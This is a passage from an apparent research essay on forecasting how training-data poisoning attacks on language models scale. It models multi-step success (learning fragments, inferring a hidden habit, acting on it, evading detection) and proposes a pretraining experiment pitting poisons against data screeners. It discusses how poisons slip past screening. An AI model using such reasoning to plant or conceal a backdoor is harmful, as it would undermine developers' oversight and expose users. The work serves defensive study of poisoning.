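where *r*, *i* and *a* are again the chances that the model learns the fragments, infers the latent and acts on it, each given that the steps before it succeeded. The new term *e* is the chance that the poison then escapes notice. With each term defined this way, the formula is exact. In practice, though, the available estimates come from separate experiments, on different models and different lessons. Multiplying them together assumes that the steps are independent, and they are not.

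One reason is that the attacker's choices affect several steps at once, as when extra fragments strengthen the lesson but also expose the pattern.

A poison that succeeds at one step can also leave evidence for a defender. When Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on data containing answers to harmful requests, OpenAI's automated checks found harmful behaviour in the finished models and disabled them. Such checks can only catch a poison that has changed the model's behaviour, so a poison that works is more likely to be caught than one that fails. Subtler behaviour may still get through. The checks stopped GPT-4o mini after it was trained on the political poison, but they let through GPT-4o, which had learned the slant almost completely.

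Models that are good at one step are probably good at others too. For illustration, suppose that half of all models infer a latent 90% of the time and then act on it 90% of the time, while the other half manage each step only 10% of the time. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying these averages gives 25%. But the average rate of completing both steps is 41%, because the same models do well at both.

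A step may also become harder when it is part of a longer task. *ImplicitHop* (2026) measured how well models follow chains of facts. With all the facts in the prompt, the model Kimi followed 99% of chains with three links, 81% with four, 58% with five and 29% with six. If every link had the same independent chance of success, the first figure would imply about 98% for six links, but each added link lowered the rate by more than the one before. When the models had to recall the facts from memory, they followed 37% to 64% of two-link chains and at most 12% of four-link chains. These results are a reason to distrust a forecast that multiplies success rates measured one step at a time, although looking up a fact is different from completing a step of an attack.

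### How steady gains can look like a jump

Getting the fragments into the training data is a fifth step. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each step succeeds 60% of the time on today's models. The whole attack then succeeds about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). If each later generation of models adds ten percentage points to every step, the attack's success rate rises to 17%, then 33%, then 59%. By then the attack is more than seven times as likely to succeed as it is today, although each step is only one and a half times as likely to.

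An evaluator who tried the attack ten times on the first generation of models would have more than a 40% chance of seeing it fail every time. Three generations later, the same evaluator would see it work more often than not, and might conclude that models had suddenly gained a new ability.

Researchers have argued about this sort of arithmetic for several years. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps mostly come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose that a model with *N* parameters gets each token right with probability

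exp[−(*N*/*c*)<sup>*α*</sup>],

where *c* is a positive constant and *α* is negative, so that the probability rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. If an answer has *L* tokens and counts only when all of them are right, accuracy is roughly

exp[−*L*(*N*/*c*)<sup>*α*</sup>].

For a long answer, the chance of getting every token right stays close to zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs quickly. The calculation is the same as for the five-step attack, with tokens in place of steps. It treats tokens as independent, although Schaeffer and colleagues admit that they are not.

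"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two metrics. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first. Scoring GPT-3's arithmetic by roughly how many digits were wrong made the sudden gains gradual. Even under the strict metric, the smallest models did better than chance when they were asked many more questions. The original tests had too few questions to measure low success rates.

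Other researchers have found sudden gains that remain when the metric changes. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used the probability of the correct answer, a continuous measure, and still saw sudden gains on two standard tests, MMLU and CommonsenseQA. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites similar work, in which abilities appeared once the error in predicting text fell below a certain point, whichever metric the researchers used. So the choice of metric explains many sudden gains but probably not all.

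The all-or-nothing measure is often the one that matters to a poisoner, because a model that leans slightly further towards trains but still books the flight hasn't done what the attacker wanted. A continuous measure is more useful for forecasting, because it may show progress before the attack starts to work. The failure on the invented couples is therefore more informative to a forecaster than the failure on the invented people, where only exact matches counted.

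### How opposite trends can cancel

Suppose a model always learns the fragments and always acts on what it infers. On a weaker model, inference succeeds with probability 0.2 and the poison escapes notice with probability 0.9. On a stronger model, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3. All four numbers are invented. The attack succeeds 18% of the time on both models, since 0.2 × 0.9 and 0.6 × 0.3 are both 0.18.

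An evaluator who measured only the final result would see no change, but a developer who doesn't check for poisons would be three times as exposed as before. The success rate in between depends on timing. If both trends are steady, inference is at 0.4 and evasion at 0.6 halfway through, so the success rate rises to 24% before it falls. If inference improves before detection does, the rate could reach 54%.

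The fall in evasion is the less certain part of this example, because no experiment has shown that stronger models detect distributed poisons more often.

### When one step is almost closed

When a model has to answer without writing out its reasoning, *i* seems to be close to zero for the Larch office poison, so gains at the other steps hardly matter. A forecaster who assumes that every step improves steadily would predict a rise that doesn't happen. Fitting a trend to *i* alone doesn't help either, because a series of scores at chance doesn't show when, or whether, they will start to rise.

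An attack that fails on one model can work on the next if the newer model can do a step that the older one could not. Bowen and colleagues describe an earlier attack that first taught a model a cipher through fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 failed to learn the cipher, so the attack did not work, but GPT-4 learned it and consistently produced harmful output.

It can also open for reasons that have little to do with size. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) compares methods of changing a single fact in a trained model, such as replacing the person that "Russ's spouse" refers to. It measures whether the model's internal state at that phrase is closer to its state for the new person or for the old one. With some methods, the state was still closer to the old one in about half of the layers examined, and the model correctly combined the new fact with another only 18% to 36% of the time. With the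 paper's own method, the state was closer to the new one in up to 84% of those layers, and the model combined the facts correctly 71% of the time.

The method also helped the model use facts it already knew. On questions where Qwen2.5-7B knew both of the facts needed, rewriting the first one in this way, without adding any information, raised accuracy from 75% to 89%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text gave 57%. Because the model already knew both facts, this result doesn't show that the method would make a model combine two invented facts.

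*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes another training change, which teaches a small model to map each bridge entity to itself. This helps the model use a person it has just identified as the starting point for the next lookup, and lets it combine facts without training on combined questions. However, the original experiments used a simplified dataset in which every possible second fact had already appeared in the second position.

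Looped models are a third possibility. A developer might adopt any of these changes to make a model better at reasoning and accidentally enable the inference across documents that these poisons rely on.

A forecast can deal with this by treating the opening of the step as a separate event. If *w* is the probability that the step opens by a given date, the overall chance of success is

*P* = *w* × *P*<sub>open</sub> + (1 − *w*) × *P*<sub>closed</sub>.

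With invented values of 0.1 for *w*, 0.3 for *P*<sub>open</sub> and practically zero for *P*<sub>closed</sub>, the result is 3%. That average describes neither outcome well, so the forecaster should also report *P*<sub>open</sub> and *P*<sub>closed</sub> separately and explain the choice of *w*.

All of this concerns inference without written reasoning. A forecast for a system that writes out its reasoning needs separate estimates of *i* and *e*, and *i* is probably much higher for such a system.

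### What to put on the horizontal axis

The measure of scale affects what a graph of success against scale can show. Parameter count works best for comparing models within one family and can mislead across families. For example, Llama 3 8B combined facts in its prompt better than research models of the same size.

Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so it reflects the amount of training text as well as the size of the model. Plotting results against computation instead of parameters also changes how steep a trend looks. In the gibberish experiment, parameters and training text both grew about 22-fold, so the largest model took about 470 times as much computation as the smallest. An effect that grows by ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters would then grow by five for each tenfold increase in computation. Comparing slopes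 from two studies therefore requires checking whether each one used parameters or computation.

Snell and colleagues instead use the model's error in predicting text, because models with the same error tend to perform similarly on other tasks even if they differ in size. This works only when the models were trained on the same data, or when the researchers measure the error on a shared set of texts.

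A capability index combines scores on many tests into one number, so it can be used to compare commercial models of unknown size. It suits questions about capability, not size, and may be a poor guide to a particular skill such as silent composition, since newer models have not always been better at it.

The index is most useful for showing how old the evidence is. The research organisation Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 125.8 on its Capabilities Index and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, at 167. GPT-4 was the strongest model in the experiments on hidden values, so a forecast for Astra has to extend their results by about 41 points. If GPT-3.5 were ten points below GPT-4, a figure chosen only for illustration, that would be about four times the gap the researchers measured between the two models. In 2024, *Connecting the Dots* judged that models of the time were unlikely to infer across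 documents in situations that matter for safety, because those would demand much more complicated inferences. That was reasonable for GPT-4, but it is weak evidence about Astra.

The comparison also has only two points. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so they can't be used to estimate the error, and a curve or a sudden step would fit equally well. The schoolteacher test shows how badly a forecast from two points can go wrong. A researcher who had tested only the two smallest sizes of GPT-3 would have predicted that the effect shrinks with size, and one who had tested only the second and third would have predicted that it doubles with each fivefold increase in size.

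### Forecasting from smaller models

Published work on forecasting has mostly dealt with useful abilities, and its record is mixed. Developers can predict the error on ordinary text quite well from smaller models. Performance on particular tasks is harder. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study, checking whether scores followed a curve of the form

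*y* = *a* exp(*cx*) + *b*,

where *y* is the score, *x* is a measure of prediction error, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted to the data. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, improved in this predictable way. On the rest, performance got worse with scale, went up and down, varied too much to show a clear curve, had no trend at all or rose suddenly.

Small changes in method could also change the result. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study and improved smoothly in another, even though both trained models on some of the same text. On BoolQ, another task, there seemed to be no trend when the models covered a narrow range of prediction error, but one appeared over a wider range. The results of the study of invented people could also depend on such choices. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) likewise describes extrapolating task performance as still difficult, even with carefully chosen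 metrics.

Snell and colleagues took on the hardest case, an ability that none of the available models has yet. They noticed that if researchers fine-tune models on a task, the ability appears in weaker models than it otherwise would, and that more fine-tuning data moves this point further down. They modelled performance as

performance = *A* × max(*E* − *loss*, 0) + *B*,

where *loss* is the model's error in predicting text, *B* is the score from guessing and *A* is how fast performance improves afterwards. Performance stays at *B* until the loss falls below *E*. They then fitted a second formula for how *E* depends on the number of fine-tuning examples *D*,

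*E*(*D*) = *k*(log *D*)<sup>*α*</sup> + *C*,

and extended it down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. (Here *k*, *α* and *C* are further constants to be fitted.) Using only versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, they predicted the point at which larger models would begin to improve on four standard tests. All four predictions were accurate to within 0.1 nats of loss.

The method can predict only a short way ahead. On two of the tests, it could predict the turning point from models trained with about a quarter of the computation needed to reach it, and on the other two, from models trained with about half. If training text grows in proportion to size, a model trained with four times as much computation has only twice as many parameters. Snell and colleagues also tried the method on a hard coding test that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 almost always failed. They predicted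 that models trained in the same way would begin to succeed at around 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, but had no larger model to check this against. They note that OpenAI has made predictions across a thousandfold increase in computation, but for abilities that models already have to some degree.

To apply this approach to distributed poisons, a forecaster would give small models practice at inferring latents and measure how much practice each size needs. If larger models need less and less, the forecaster could estimate the size at which they would need none. This looks hard for the Larch office poison, because practice on some invented couples did not help Llama 3 8B with the others, so there is no turning point to extrapolate from. Nobody has tried the method on latents built up from many examples, but it has a better chance there because GPT-3.5 already does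 better than guessing.

### A test that would support a forecast

A useful test would extend the one suggested earlier for invented biographies. It would mix fragments into the pretraining text of one model family at five or more sizes. The latents would be harmless habits of invented assistants, of varying difficulty. The easiest would be a simple preference, such as Tilda's for trains. A harder one would apply only under a condition, such as when the traveller comes from a particular office. The hardest would require the model to combine two invented facts from separate documents.

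The main measurement would be the dose for 50% success. For a model of a given size, the researchers could fit

*p*(*k*) = *m* / [1 + (*h*/*k*)<sup>*s*</sup>],

where *k* is the number of fragments, *m* is the level at which success stops rising, *h* is the number of fragments that gets halfway to *m*, and *s* describes how sharply success rises. If *m* is above 0.5, the dose for 50% success is

*D*<sub>50</sub> = *h* / (2*m* − 1)<sup>1/*s*</sup>.

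If *m* is 0.5 or less, no dose is enough, and the researchers would report *m* itself. They should also record the probability of each correct answer.

Training a separate model for every dose would cost too much. The researchers could instead put hundreds of invented assistants into the same corpus, each with its own habit and its own number of fragments, and obtain the whole dose-response curve from one training run per model size. However, with so many examples, the models might learn that invented assistants usually have habits, which would make inference easier than in a real attack. A few extra runs with a single assistant would show how much this matters. The researchers would also need to repeat some runs with different random seeds, since chance can greatly affect success.

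Two comparisons would help to explain any trend. In the first, the documents for some assistants would state the habit outright. If the number of documents needed falls by the same factor for both kinds as models get larger, the gain probably comes from better learning or better use of what the model has learned. If it falls faster for the distributed version, the models are getting better at inference. In the second, the reports for other assistants would have the same style but no consistent habit. A change in the model's behaviour towards those assistants would be drift, like that in the experiment with sports teams.

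Detection should also be measured in numbers of fragments. A clean model of the same size would screen the documents in batches, without any hint about what to look for, and flag suspicious patterns. The researchers would set the threshold so that it raised false alarms on no more than 1% of ordinary assistants, including some that really do have strong habits. They would then find the number of fragments at which the screener catches half of the planted habits and compare it with *D*<sub>50</sub>. If the screener needs 200 fragments but the poison needs only 50, an attacker could plant enough for the poison to work and still often escape detection. A forecast depends on whether that gap widens or narrows as both models grow. Repeating the screening with the strongest available model would show how much a developer gains by checking the data with a better model than the one it is training.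 The researchers should also question the poisoned models themselves, since a model might report a habit that a screener missed.

The smaller models would need careful tuning. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 268 million parameters and found that small ones are much more sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no regular relation between size and prediction error. The relation was clear with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. Poor tuning could therefore hide a real trend in the poisoning test or create a false one. The researchers should choose the settings that best predict ordinary text, as a developer would, not those that make the poison work best. Even then, these findings may apply only in part, because Lourie and colleagues changed the model while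 holding the data fixed, and they expect research on changes to the data to need other methods.

Before training the largest model, the researchers should predict its *D*<sub>50</sub> and the screener's threshold from the smaller models alone, and publish those predictions with error ranges. If the largest model's results fall outside those ranges, forecasts for even larger models would deserve little confidence.
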